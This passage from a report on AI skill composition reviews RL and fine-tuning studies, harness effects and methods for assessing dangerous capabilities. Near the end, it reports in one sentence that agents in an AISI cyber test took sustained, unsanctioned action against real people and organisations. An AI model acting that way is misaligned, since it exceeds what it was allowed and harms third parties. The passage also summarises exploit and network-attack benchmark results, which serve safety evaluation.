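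Yuan and colleagues also compared the models when each had many attempts at a problem. On problems with one or two functions, the gap between the starting model and the RL-trained one shrank as attempts increased, as Yue and colleagues would expect. On problems with five functions, the gap grew from about 4 percentage points at pass@1 to about 25 at pass@1024. So RL did more on these problems than raise the frequency of answers that were already common.

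The RL-trained model was still far from reliable, with only 30% accuracy on three functions combined. Even 75% accuracy on single functions would give a product baseline of 42% for three.

Before RL on pairs, more than half of the model's answers to three-function problems ignored the nesting, for example by dealing with only one function. More than a third misread how the functions fitted together. After RL on pairs, the model never ignored the nesting, and most of its remaining mistakes came from applying a single function wrongly. The first stage of training, which used only single functions, may have given the model a habit of dealing with one function and stopping, and RL on pairs may have partly undone it. A general-purpose model with more varied training might have less of this habit to begin with.

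Yuan and colleagues then asked whether practice at combining skills in one task helps in another. They tested this on Countdown, in which the player must reach a target number by doing arithmetic on given numbers. None of the models had been trained on Countdown with RL.

| Countdown basics learned first? | RL on string functions | Accuracy with three numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | None | about 17% |
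| Yes | Single functions only | about 20% |
| Yes | Single functions and pairs | 35% |
| No | Single functions and pairs | complete failure |

Practice at combining string functions roughly doubled the model's score on Countdown, but only if it already had the component skills of Countdown. With four numbers, the same model managed about 6% and the others almost nothing. This is one transfer between two puzzles, and the model may have learned something as simple as carrying a multi-step calculation through to the end. Even so, an assessor can't assume that a model lacks practice at combining just because none of that practice came from the field of X. (The result also matters for what developers might withhold from training, a later topic.)

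### Two results that seem to conflict

*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) reports a case in which RL could not get a model to start combining skills. The problems use arithmetic on the numbers 0 to 10, where totals wrap around at 11, and arbitrary symbols replace the numbers. Some give a starting number and a list of steps to apply. Others give the result and ask for the starting number. In a combined problem, the answer to each part goes into the next.

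Krishnamurthy and colleagues trained two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate worked solutions. One version saw only single problems, while the other also saw two-part chains. Both versions then had RL on chains of three to five parts. The version that had seen two-part chains improved substantially, while the other didn't improve at all, although it had the individual skills. Krishnamurthy and colleagues conclude that RL can extend an existing ability to combine skills but can't create one, and they acknowledge that this is in tension with the results of Yuan and colleagues.

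Another experiment compared models that had seen only solutions that work forwards through the steps, only solutions that work backwards, or a random mixture. RL on longer problems raised accuracy on those problems from 57% to 58% for the forward-only model, from 25% to 51% for the backward-only model, and from 47% to 96% for the mixed model. The mixed model improved mainly because RL taught it which method suited which problem. None of the models developed a new method. When the RL problems were no longer than the worked examples, the mixed model reached only 60%, and the other two got slightly worse.

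By contrast, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) argue in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* that RL can build new procedures. They trained a small transformer from scratch on rules for rewriting strings of letters. One rule might turn "ae" into "c" and another "bc" into "a". In the RL stage, the model had to reduce a long string to a single letter within 256 tokens. On the harder problems, applying one rule at a time exceeded that limit, so the model could succeed only by merging steps, such as turning "bae" directly into "a".

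The starting model rarely managed this. In 1,024 attempts at each problem, it solved 3 of the 16 problems that ran over the limit by one step, 1 of the 16 that ran over by two, and none at the two hardest levels. After RL, the model could solve problems even at those levels within 16 attempts. Merged steps started becoming common after about 5,000 rounds of training and outnumbered single steps by about 12,500.

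RFT helped more at first but then stalled. It produced plenty of shortcuts, most of them invalid. Abdulsalam and colleagues trace the difference to the failed answers, which RFT throws away. In a group of G answers with s successes, suppose that a particular step appears in a of the successes and b of the failures. Leaving aside some technical corrections, RL makes the step more likely if

a/s > b/(G − s)

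In a group of eight answers, an invalid shortcut might appear in one of the two successes and five of the six failures. RL discourages the shortcut because it is more common among the failures (83%) than the successes (50%). RFT trains the model only on the two successes, so it teaches the model to copy the shortcut from one of them. This difference may help explain why RFT did so badly on the string functions.

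Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose language model, on simplifying logic circuits. Fine-tuning taught the model to remove one gate at a time, but harder circuits again needed more steps than the length limit allowed. After RL, the model solved 57 of 160 such circuits within 16 attempts, whereas the starting model rarely solved any in 1,024. In 7 of 9 suitable circuits, it also applied a shortcut that RL had never required, though this closely resembled the ones it had practised. It never found a structurally different shortcut in the 11 circuits that called for one.

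These procedures are new only in a narrow sense. The starting models already knew the individual steps, and the length limit ruled out the ordinary solution. RL taught the models to merge familiar steps, which is closer to Anderson's account of how practice makes a sequence fluent than to a first attempt at joining unrelated skills.

Early exposure to sequences mattered here too. Two models saw about the same share of reducing steps in pretraining, but the one that saw fewer of them in a row developed fewer valid shortcuts. Both teams therefore found that RL depended on earlier training on consecutive steps, so they disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

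### How often the starting model already succeeds

Differences in how often the starting models already solved the combined tasks by chance might explain the remaining conflict. Qu tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. In that order, they turn 48213 into 82134 and then into 12134. Each problem needed two to four operations, with each kind used at least once.

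Qu fine-tuned three small models on different mixtures of single operations and combinations, then trained all three with the same RL on combinations. The table shows accuracy on a single attempt before and after RL.

| Training before RL | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both operations, separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 0% → 0% |
| The same, plus 100 combinations | 6% → 45% | 55% → 98% | 5% → 31% |
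| The same, plus 300 combinations | 75% → 99% | 96% → 99% | 19% → 87% |
| Only the first operation, plus 300 combinations | 0.3% → 17% | 0.1% → 23% | 0.5% → 40% |

All three models in the first row performed each operation almost perfectly on its own, but before RL none solved any of the 150 test problems in 64 attempts at each. The two Qwen models learned nothing from RL, while Gemma reached 48%. Gemma improved because it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each before RL, as its training logs later showed.

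That could mean as few as six successes in 128,000 attempts. At that rate, an assessor who made 1,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of seeing no successes, and so of getting no warning of what RL was about to do. A large developer's training run may include many more attempts than Qu's, and so produce even rarer successes.

Testing the components separately would also have misled an assessor about the models in the last row. These models almost never performed the second operation correctly on its own, but they used it correctly in some complete solutions, and RL built on those solutions. Qu therefore doesn't claim that component scores improve the forecast once the success rate on whole solutions is known.

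Chance success fits most of the other results. Yuan and colleagues trained their model with RL on pairs that it could often solve beforehand with enough attempts. In the rewriting experiment of Abdulsalam and colleagues, 60% of the RL problems came from the easiest level, where the starting model solved half of the test problems within 64 attempts. The failures of RL on separate skills don't need this explanation, because that training never rewarded a combination.

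The case of Krishnamurthy and colleagues is less clear. They don't report how often their models solved the chains before RL. Their RL also began with chains of three to five parts, which are harder to solve by luck than the pairs Yuan and colleagues began with.

A lack of reward can't fully explain that result, however. With only 11 possible answers, a blind guess would be right about 9% of the time, and a group of eight guesses would include a correct one more than half the time. But a correct guess contains the same steps as a wrong one, so by the inequality above, RL can't favour one set of steps over another. Chance successes matter only when the model combined the skills, and an assessor who counts all right answers can badly overestimate how often that happened.

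Qu's experiment is small, with toy operations, models of under 2 billion parameters and only 150 rounds of RL. It shows that chance success can decide whether RL works, but not that chance success explains every difference between the other studies, which also differed in their models and earlier training.

RFT did poorly, but in Qu's table, fine-tuning on 300 combinations took Qwen3-1.7B from 0% to 75% before any RL. Qu's models had less to generalise than Yuan and colleagues' model, because Qu's test used the same two operations as the examples, while Yuan and colleagues tested functions that the model had never practised combining. When He and colleagues fine-tuned a model on worked solutions, it also did well on problems of familiar length, but it did much worse than an RL-trained model on longer ones. Still, fine-tuning on Skill-Mix texts did carry over to held-out skills, so an assessor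 shouldn't dismiss combinations in a training record just because they were examples to imitate.

### Which combinations the model practised

Researchers can use Countdown to test larger combinations separately from differently shaped ones. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with RL on puzzles with three and four numbers. Within 32 attempts, the trained models solved 68% to 75% of five-number puzzles and 41% to 45% of six-number ones.

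In another run, the researchers removed every training puzzle whose solution had the form A ÷ B + C or a four-number extension of it. The model still learned to use the missing forms, starting with the three-number one. Before RL, the model could write expressions of these forms, but it very rarely wrote one that solved the given puzzle, even with 512 times as many attempts as in training. So RL taught the model when to use forms it could already write.

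Some shapes of expression stayed difficult. The numbers 3, 3, 8 and 8 make 24 as 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3). A model that writes from left to right has to write "8 ÷" before the part in brackets that justifies it. When the smallest model divided one number by a group of the other three, as in this example, its answer was correct 61% of the time, compared with 88% when it divided one pair by another. The gap was narrower in the largest model, at 80% against 91%.

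Park and colleagues looked for the same tendency in a 32-billion-parameter model that writes computer-checked mathematical proofs. Proofs that left most of the work for the second of two subtasks made up 35% of its fine-tuning examples but 29% of the proofs it wrote for the same statements after RL. This evidence is indirect because they had to use the fine-tuning examples as a stand-in for the model before RL. Still, it suggests that practising easy shapes may help less with a task X in which an early choice depends on work that comes much later.

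*Composition-RL* moves the question to ordinary mathematics. Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Composition-RL*, built chains from existing problems by making a number in the second depend on the answer to the first. In their example, the first answer is 7, and the second problem replaces one of its numbers with Y, where "Y is 6 less than" that answer. They then tested models on chains of three problems:

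| Model | RL on single problems | RL on chained pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 40% | 69% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46% | 74% |
| Qwen3-14B | 70% | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 58% | 78% |

Practice on pairs again helped with chains of three. But models with no chained problems in their RL already solved 40% to 70% of the chains, compared with near-zero scores in the string experiments. Ordinary mathematics problems often need several skills, and pretraining includes many worked solutions. A large general-purpose model has therefore rarely been trained on components alone, even if its developer never set out to teach combination.

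Comparisons with training sets of equal size show that the chained problems helped because the model had to find a result and then use it. Across six benchmarks of mathematics and general knowledge, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 28.1% after RL on single problems and 30.3% after RL on chained pairs. The average was 24.8% when Xu and colleagues placed the two problems one after the other without linking them, and 28.0% when they kept the link but supplied the first answer.

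Developers have a practical reason to train this way. After the first few hundred steps of ordinary RL, the 4-billion-parameter model answered about 75% of its training problems correctly on every attempt, so it could learn nothing more from them. Chaining made old problems hard enough to be useful again. It also worked across subjects. Training on chains of a physics problem and a mathematics problem raised the average to 32.6%, compared with 29.5% for RL on mathematics followed by RL on physics. An assessor should expect to find such chains in the records of recent models, perhaps under a name like "data augmentation".

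### Reading a training record

An assessor with access to the record, or to the people who made it, can work through these checks:

1. **Look for combined tasks under other names.** Multi-step mathematics, coding projects and tool use all count, including those from fields unrelated to X.
2. **See whether later steps needed earlier results.** Problems placed side by side are much weaker practice than problems in which one answer feeds the next.
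3. **Ask how often the model solved the combined tasks before RL.** The figure should come from the RL training problems themselves, with the number of attempts, and should exclude lucky guesses.
4. **Compare the practised combinations with X.** Count the steps and the changes of skill, and note whether X has branches to merge or early choices that depend on later work.
5. **Check every component of X separately.** Practice at combining doesn't supply a missing skill. If the model fails a component test, try the skill inside a harmless combined task before concluding that it is missing.
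6. **Find out how the model practised.** RL on combinations has usually carried over to larger ones better than imitation has, but examples to imitate can create the first successes that RL needs.
7. **Ask who could train the model further.** In Qu's experiment, 100 examples of combinations followed by a short run of RL took one model from 0% to 45%, so a record that contains only components is little reassurance about a model that others can fine-tune.

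## Allowing for prompts and agent software that do the combining

A user can give a model a plan without retraining it. The plan may come from the prompt, from reasoning the model writes before it answers, or from the agent software. A test of the model alone can therefore understate what a deployed system does. For example, least-to-most prompting succeeded on SCAN with a page of text in the prompt and no retraining.

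### Plans in the prompt

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Skills-in-Context*, introduced a prompt with three parts:

1. A short list of skills, each with a name, a description and a small example. The skill "last letter", for instance, turns "apple" into "e".
2. A few worked combinations, usually two, in which each step names the skill it uses.
3. The new question.

One worked example combines two skills to find the last letters of "apple, banana". The first skill puts the words in a list, and the second, "last letter", runs once on each word, giving "e a". With only two-word examples in its prompt, ChatGPT scored 100% on lists of 12 words. It scored 72.5% with ordinary *chain-of-thought* prompting, where the examples show intermediate steps but don't name skills.

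Chen and colleagues also removed parts of the prompt to see which mattered. The task was to choose numbers from a list of eight to get the largest total without choosing two neighbours.

| Prompt given to ChatGPT | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 72% |
| Skill list, and steps that name their skills | 98% |
| Steps that name their skills, without the list | 94% |
| Skill list, with steps that don't name skills | 82% |

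Linking each step to a skill evidently mattered more than listing the skills. The list doesn't have to be complete. On MATH, GPT-4 scored 56% with this kind of prompt and 50% with a chain-of-thought prompt. About 24% of the skills its solutions cited were not in the prompt. One solution used the angle bisector theorem and Heron's formula, neither of which was in the prompt. A user can therefore supply part of a plan and let the model fill in the rest.

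Examples of separate skills can hurt performance if nothing shows how they fit into the combined task. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, tested 12 open models on pairs of word operations marked by arbitrary symbols. An asterisk before two words means "replace each with its opposite", and a hash after them means "swap them", so `* Rich Humble #` should become "Proud Poor". The prompts didn't explain the symbols, but gave examples of each operation alone and of both together, in random order.

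Accuracy rose with more combined examples but usually fell with more examples of single operations. The models often treated the question as another single-operation example and performed only that operation. Showing the intermediate result in the combined examples didn't reliably help. One model correctly turned `* Grow Respect #` into `Shrink Disrespect #`, but then applied both operations in the second step, when only the swap remained.

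Liu and colleagues then rewrote every example as a record that labelled the input, the intermediate result and the final answer, with question marks for any missing part. An example of swapping alone had question marks in place of the input. With 30 examples of each operation and two that combined them, average accuracy across the 12 models was 64% with plain examples, 67% with intermediate results and 73% with the labelled records.

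In both experiments, models did best when the prompt showed which skill belonged to which step. Chen and colleagues' skill list helped even when the steps didn't name skills (82% compared with 72%), probably because the names and descriptions explained what each item was for. Models given unexplained symbols had to guess what each one was for.

These scores come from older or smaller models, and Liu and colleagues didn't test the strongest ones of their time. Even so, if a model fails after seeing examples of each component skill, the tester should name the skills and work through a harmless combination before concluding that the model can't combine them.

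### Reasoning in one long text

A model that writes out its reasoning can make the plan itself. But it ordinarily keeps all its reasoning in a single text, which it reads in full before adding each word. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects performance on tasks longer than those in training.

They trained small transformers to evaluate nested expressions, keeping only the last digit of each result. In add(square(double(2)), 1), doubling gives 4, squaring gives 16, which is kept as 6, and adding 1 gives 7. One model read the full record of the calculation at every step. The other opened a fresh context for each subproblem and passed only the answer back to the calculation that needed it.

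Both models were nearly perfect on calculations of the same length as those in training. When the record was 1.5 to 2 times as long as the longest in training, accuracy was 14.2% with the full record and 99.6% with fresh contexts. When it was more than five times as long as the longest in training, accuracy was 9.7% with the full record and 76.4% with fresh contexts.

The model with the full record had learned shortcuts. During training, for instance, an earlier result still visible in the record might happen to equal the final answer, so the model could learn to copy it. Yang and colleagues prove that such a model could in principle represent the correct rule, but training may produce a simpler rule that fits the same examples.

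With fresh contexts, the model sees only a part Π(x) of the full record x. If its output depends only on Π(x) and is correct on every record in training, it is also correct on any new record x′ for which Π(x′) matches something it saw in training, even if the rest of the task is entirely different. This guarantee covers only familiar subproblems, and accuracy fell at the greatest lengths partly because some subproblems were longer than any in training.

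The experiment used small networks trained from scratch on toy arithmetic, so it demonstrates a mechanism but doesn't measure how often large reasoning models fail this way. It offers one reason separate calls can succeed where a single long text fails.

### A harness that keeps each call familiar

*Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) applies the same idea to large models. It describes a task as *locally in-distribution* if every call to the model receives a familiar input that it can handle, even though the whole task is new. The paper uses "in-distribution" loosely, for any prompt that a model can reasonably answer, whereas the term usually means similar to the training data.

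Many agent harnesses add every action and result to a growing prompt, which looks less and less like anything the model has practised on. Zhang and colleagues mainly studied a recursive harness that works differently:

1. The harness stores the long material in a Python session. The main model, called the *root*, receives the question and the size of the material, but not the material itself.
2. The root writes code to inspect a small sample and plans how to divide the work.
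3. Its code cuts the material into pieces and sends them to separate calls to a language model. Each call sees only its own piece and instructions.
4. The code collects the replies. The root checks the result and submits an answer, or writes more code.

Suppose the task is to count the questions about places in a long list. The root can send the questions out in batches for labelling and add up the labels with code. If the list becomes eight times as long, the program makes more calls, but each call looks much the same.

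In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues used RL to train a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on short versions of six kinds of task. With the recursive harness, they trained only the root's behaviour. The table shows average scores out of 100 on the long versions, before and after training.

| Task | Length compared with training | Bare model | Recursive harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find specified passages in a very long text | 64 times | 0 → 1 | 2 → 88 |
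| Follow links through a network | 2–8 times | 8 → 8 | 30 → 98 |
| Answer questions about long documents | 8 times | 30 → 37 | 26 → 40 |
| Label many entries and summarise the labels | 8 times | 32 → 32 | 32 → 60 |
| Label entries and list the pairs that match | 4 times | 24 → 28 | 18 → 75 |
| Choose the best answer from a long list | 16 times | 28 → 36 | 24 → 46 |

Training on short tasks carried over to long ones far better with the harness, although half of the final scores were still 60 or below. The largest gain came partly from access to the text, since the longest inputs ran to millions of tokens, far beyond the bare model's normal limit, and a technique for extending that limit didn't solve the problem. The test sets were also small, at 20 to 115 questions each.

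Two kinds of reuse seem to explain the gains. For finding passages and following links, the model could write a program that worked at any length, and a simpler harness with code but no delegated calls also did well on these tasks (56 and 84 after training). Labelling entries requires judging meaning, which a short program can't do, and the simpler harness scored 0 on the first labelling task after training.

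Training also carried over to new subjects when the tasks had the same structure. A model that learned to label questions by type improved at labelling spam, and one that practised matching texts by writing style improved at matching mathematics problems. Learning to find opinions in tweets also helped a model find errors in chatbot transcripts. The recursive harness generalised best in all three cases.

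Zhang and colleagues define "familiar" so loosely that a task dividing neatly isn't enough to show that it is locally in-distribution. The individual calls need testing too. Where correct labels were available for each piece, they found that accuracy on the pieces was similarly high in the training tasks and the new ones, and that the root's actions on new tasks often resembled those from successful training runs. But resemblance wasn't always enough. Pi, a conventional coding agent, sometimes repeated strategies that had worked on short tasks, such as writing out long intermediate lists by hand, and failed on longer ones.

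### Where the 26.9% gain came from

The harder test used eight benchmarks of long tasks, including legal and other expert writing, searches through large collections, and questions about very long documents. These are the average scores for two base models:

| System | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Bare model | 22.6 | 30.5 |
| Pi | 19.0 | 34.9 |
| Recursive harness, no extra training | 15.3 | 46.1 |
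| The same harness, after RL on the six short tasks | 22.3 | 48.5 |
| The same harness, after RL on synthetic tasks | 25.0 | 52.9 |
| RLM-27B: the same harness, after fine-tuning on synthetic tasks | – | 58.5 |

RLM-27B is Qwen3.8-27B after further training for this harness. Zhang and colleagues report a 26.9% relative gain from that training, from 46.1 to 58.5, or 12.4 points. The harness alone had already added 15.6 points to the bare model's score, more than half of the full 28-point difference. A tester who examined only the bare model would have missed that 15.6-point gain, which required no retraining.

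The same harness lowered the weaker model's score by 7 points. A harness can give a model more ways to fail, such as writing bad code or delegating poorly, and the model needs enough skill to use it.

Practice on the six short tasks raised the stronger model's score by only 2.4 points. Zhang and colleagues chose benchmarks that didn't directly share the structure of those tasks, so this result better shows how much practice helps when the target differs from it. RLM-27B's larger gain depended on help with the structure. For each benchmark, Claude Opus 5.5 examined separate public examples and several attempts by the base model, then proposed a program for dividing the task. It also built synthetic tasks with different content that the same program could solve. RLM-27B learned mostly from about 8,000 examples of a root following such programs. In some of these examples, the delegated calls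 were fake and returned prepared answers.

RLM-27B is therefore strong evidence that a model can learn a way of dividing work without seeing the content of the final task. A stronger model had found that division in advance, so the result isn't evidence that a 27-billion-parameter model can find the right division for an unfamiliar kind of task. An assessor should remember that a user may have access to a stronger model too.

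A last experiment tested whether the harness could combine whole solutions. Zhang and colleagues took 87 tasks that RLM-27B solved 97.5% of the time and chained them in fours, so that each correct answer unlocked the next task. Multiplying the four success rates gives a baseline of about 90%, even without the second attempt allowed on each task. RLM-27B completed 55.2% of the chains when it worked through all four tasks in one root conversation. Handing the remaining tasks to a fresh copy of the harness helped only after the model had been trained on examples of that strategy, which raised completion to 77.5%. A hint to use it, without the training, lowered completion to 47.2%.

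### Finding the split

The strongest demonstration of splitting avoids the problem of finding the split. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used language models to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 2^20 − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. They gave each move to a separate call and repeated the call until one answer was k votes ahead of any other. If the correct answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, it wins with probability

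1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

At p = 99% with a single vote per move, solving the whole puzzle would be practically impossible. By this formula, a lead of three votes gives about a 34% chance of a perfect run, and a lead of four gives about 99%. When a task consists of small, repeated steps, a few extra votes per step can therefore guard against compounding errors.

The method requires that someone has already defined the steps and that the correct answer is the model's most likely one at every step. Voting corrects random errors, but it reinforces errors the model makes consistently. If a model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time and the correct answer 40% of the time, requiring a lead of four votes lowers the chance of a correct result from 40% to about 16%.

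Models can often produce a split themselves when the structure is fairly standard. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) reports that a 72-billion-parameter open model usually wrote usable ones for questions that required several facts, though weaker models were less dependable. As the title indicates, splitting doesn't supply a fact that the model lacks. (A user can put missing knowledge in the prompt, which complicates data filtering, the subject of a later section.)

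Managing other models may be harder than writing a list of subquestions. *Can AI Models Direct Each Other?* (2026) describes software projects in which one model directed another. When the manager could read the code, it sometimes wrongly concluded that the problem was already fixed, and the pair solved at most one of five tasks. The pair solved three when the manager could not read the code but could ask for more information. Five tasks are far too few for a firm conclusion. The paper's explanation is that models are trained to reason and act in one continuous session and have little practice at doing only one or the other. Training of the kind Zhang and colleagues used might well correct this weakness.

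### Tasks that don't divide well

Dividing work among several agents makes performance worse on some tasks. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, keeping the tools, prompts and computing budget the same. On financial analysis, a team with a central coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent in relative terms. On a game that required sequential planning, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%.

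In financial analysis, separate agents can often examine separate documents. In a plan where each action changes the options for the next, agents have to keep updating one another on the current state, and information may get lost in the messages. Checking also limited errors, which by Kim and colleagues' measure grew 17.2-fold when agents worked independently and 4.4-fold when a coordinator checked their results.

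Part of the loss came from the equal budgets, since a team used some of its budget to communicate. A user can avoid this restriction by giving the team a larger budget than a single agent would need. Even so, a team may not be the strongest harness, since extra agents tended to lower scores on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time.

The dependency graph of a task X gives a first indication of whether dividing the task is likely to work. Separate branches with short results suit delegation. A long chain of steps can also suit it, as the Towers of Hanoi did, if a short description of the current state contains everything the next step needs. Division is least promising when each step depends on many earlier details that nobody can summarise reliably.

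### Choosing the harness to test

The practical rule is to test a model in the strongest harness a user could plausibly build, and to report which one was used. Researchers disagree about how much the choice of harness matters. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models with three harnesses on general-assistant tasks such as web research and file reading. One harness was a simple loop of reasoning and acting. The other two had a separate planning stage, and one of them also had a reviewer.

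On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7's score differed between harnesses by 28 percentage points when Starace excluded runs affected by a software fault, and by 14 points when those runs counted as failures. For GPT-5.5 the difference was only 6 points. The prediction that stronger models would depend less on the harness therefore failed, at least in this group. The simple loop had somewhat different tools, so planning may not account for the whole difference.

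*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) found much less variation in long AI research and development tasks. Three leading models ranked in the same order under each of three established coding harnesses. Changing the harness shifted a model's best score in three attempts by at most 0.035 and its average score by at most 0.055. Switching between mature, general-purpose harnesses may therefore change little, although a harness suited to the structure of a particular task can still make a large difference.

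A harness with more features doesn't reliably perform better. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, concludes that a minimal harness with well-chosen tools can nearly match a full-featured one. It lists GPT-4o scores from 23.2% to 38.8% on a software repair benchmark, depending on the harness. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) notes that six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another on a related benchmark when they all used the same harness. Switching harnesses can easily change a score by more than that, so a score reported without naming the harness may reveal little about the model.

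An average score can also hide a harness's effect on the one task an assessor cares about. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that changing the harness can change which tasks a model solves without improving its overall score. Trying several harnesses on a specific task X is therefore safer than adopting the one with the highest benchmark average.

To find a strong setup, the assessor can build harmless tasks with the same dependency graph as X and try them with the bare model, a simple agent loop and a harness that splits the work. At least one setup should include a good plan written by an expert or a stronger model, since a real user might have one. The assessor should then measure the best setup on fresh tasks, because it may have won the small comparison by chance.

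The test report should give the harness's version, its tools, the spending limit and the number of attempts. It should also say who supplied the plan and whether the model was trained for that harness. Kwa and colleagues treat their published time horizons as lower bounds because better preparation of the model and its software could raise them, and scores on this test should be treated the same way. Qwen3.8-27B's score rose from 30.5 to 46.1 with no change to the model, so a low score can become outdated when someone releases a better harness.

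## Judging whether a dangerous task is a new combination of harmless skills

The methods in the previous sections apply to any task X. If X is dangerous, an assessor also has to work out what makes it hard, because that determines which tests are informative and which precautions could help.

### Four accounts of a dangerous task

On the *combination account*, X needs only skills that harmless work also uses, joined in a way the model never saw in training. A fake invoice takes the same writing, layout and arithmetic as an honest one. If this account is right, a model's scores on those skills and on harmless tasks with a similar dependency graph should predict its success at X. Any developer's models should also gain the ability once their general skills are good enough, whether or not anyone intended it.

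On the *missing-knowledge account*, a dangerous task requires hazard-specific knowledge as well as ordinary skills. A banknote counterfeiter, for example, has to know about security features that most printers never deal with. A model without that knowledge should manage most of the task, fail repeatedly at the steps that need it, and succeed if the prompt supplies it. Two models with equal general skills could therefore perform very differently if only one was trained on such material.

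On the *outside-limit account*, the limit is something outside the model, such as materials, equipment, access or hands-on experience. A counterfeiter, for example, also needs special paper and a press. If this account is right, better models should make little difference to what people achieve, and results should depend heavily on who is using the model.

Finally, on the *direct-training account*, the developer trained the model on X or on something very close to it. The model should do better at X than its scores on the parts suggest, and its performance should drop when a tester changes X in ways the training didn't cover. Other models with similar general skills should do worse at X.

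Suppose we forecast from tests of the harmless parts that the model will succeed at X 40% of the time. A 38% success rate in a safe simulation of X fits the combination account. A rate of 2%, with nearly every failure at the same step, suggests missing knowledge. A rate of 85% suggests direct training, although a model that repairs its own mistakes can also exceed the forecast. A simulation usually can't reveal an outside limit, because it leaves out the materials, equipment or opponents that impose it.

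A task can fit several accounts at once, as counterfeiting does, and can move from one to another. For example, a user's lack of skill is an outside limit while the user has to do most of the work, but matters much less once an agent can do the work alone.

### The objection that every task is a combination

One objection to the combination account is that every task becomes a combination of harmless skills if one divides it finely enough. A language model writes one token at a time, and choosing a token is harmless, so even the most specialised plan would count as a new arrangement of familiar tokens. The account can also be made to fit any test result, because someone can always list ordinary skills that explain a success or name a missing skill that explains a failure.

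The objection is correct about the unrestricted claim, which no result could refute. An assessor can make a version that might fail by fixing the list of skills in advance:

1. List the skills that X needs. Stop dividing at skills that some ordinary job or course would teach and test separately.
2. For each skill, name the harmless work that uses it. If there is hardly any, count it as hazard-specific knowledge.
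3. Measure the skills on harmless tasks, along with some harmless combinations that have the same shape as X.
4. Write down a forecast for X, with a range, and say which results would count against the combination account.
5. Test several models of different strengths on a safe simulation of X.
6. Check whether the forecast did better than one based on the models' general ability alone.

Strong models do well at nearly everything, so high scores on the listed skills will go with high scores on X even if the list is wrong. A better test compares two models with the same overall ability, one of which is weak at a listed skill. If X combines the listed skills, that model should do worse at X, mostly at the steps that use the weak skill, whereas a forecast from general ability alone would predict equal scores.

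Step 5 needs serious precautions. In 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed on its blog that agents in one of its routine cyber tests had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes ExploitBench, a test built by outside academics that partly helps in judging whether a dangerous task is a new combination of harmless skills. In the test, a model must turn a known and already repaired software flaw into a working attack. The designers split this work into 16 capabilities in five tiers, and a program checks each one separately, so nobody can change the list to fit the results.

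The models separated clearly on this ladder. All of them could trigger the flaws, which is the bottom of it. Among the Claude models, only those since Claude Opus 4.6 made progress beyond that. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached the top for 21 of the 41 flaws, while no other model got there for even one in the standard harness. (One other model did so for two flaws in a proprietary harness.)

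However, these 16 capabilities are milestones within an attack, and the test doesn't measure them on harmless work. It shows where each model stops but not why. To test the combination account, researchers would have to measure the corresponding harmless skills, such as debugging and understanding unfamiliar code, and check whether they predict how far a model gets through the milestones.

### Isolated cyber exercises and whole attacks

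AISI has tested models on both isolated exercises and long simulations, so its results come closer than most to a comparison of separate skills with whole tasks. The exercises require a model to find a weakness in a small, self-contained system and retrieve hidden text, while the simulations require it to work its way through a whole network.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the hardest exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested models on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a weakly defended company network that it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts, and got through 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

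Multiplying 73% by itself 32 times would give a predicted success rate of about 0.004%, which is several thousand times too low. The exercises are expert puzzles, while many steps in a simulated attack are probably routine, and an agent can often see that a step has failed and try something else. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a 30% success rate overall would require a success rate of about 96% on each step. The 73% is therefore a poor measure of the skills needed in the simulation, even though both tests are about hacking.

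The three complete runs account for 96 of the 220 steps behind the average of 22, so the seven failed runs averaged about 18 steps each. If every step had carried equal risk, the failed runs would have ended after about 12 steps on average. The harder steps may come later, or a few particular steps may stop most runs. In either case, an assessor would learn more from identifying those steps than from another average.

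By May 2026 the isolated exercises had become so easy that they no longer distinguished the leading models. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest exercises on every attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth after AISI removed a limit on its computing budget. Both models were much less reliable in the simulations. The table adds the later results.

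| Simulation | What it involves | Complete successes |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | 32 steps through a weakly defended company network | Mythos Preview: 3 of 10, then 6 of 10 for a newer version. GPT-5.5: 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | A network that includes industrial control systems | Newer version of Mythos Preview: 3 of 10. No earlier model succeeded |
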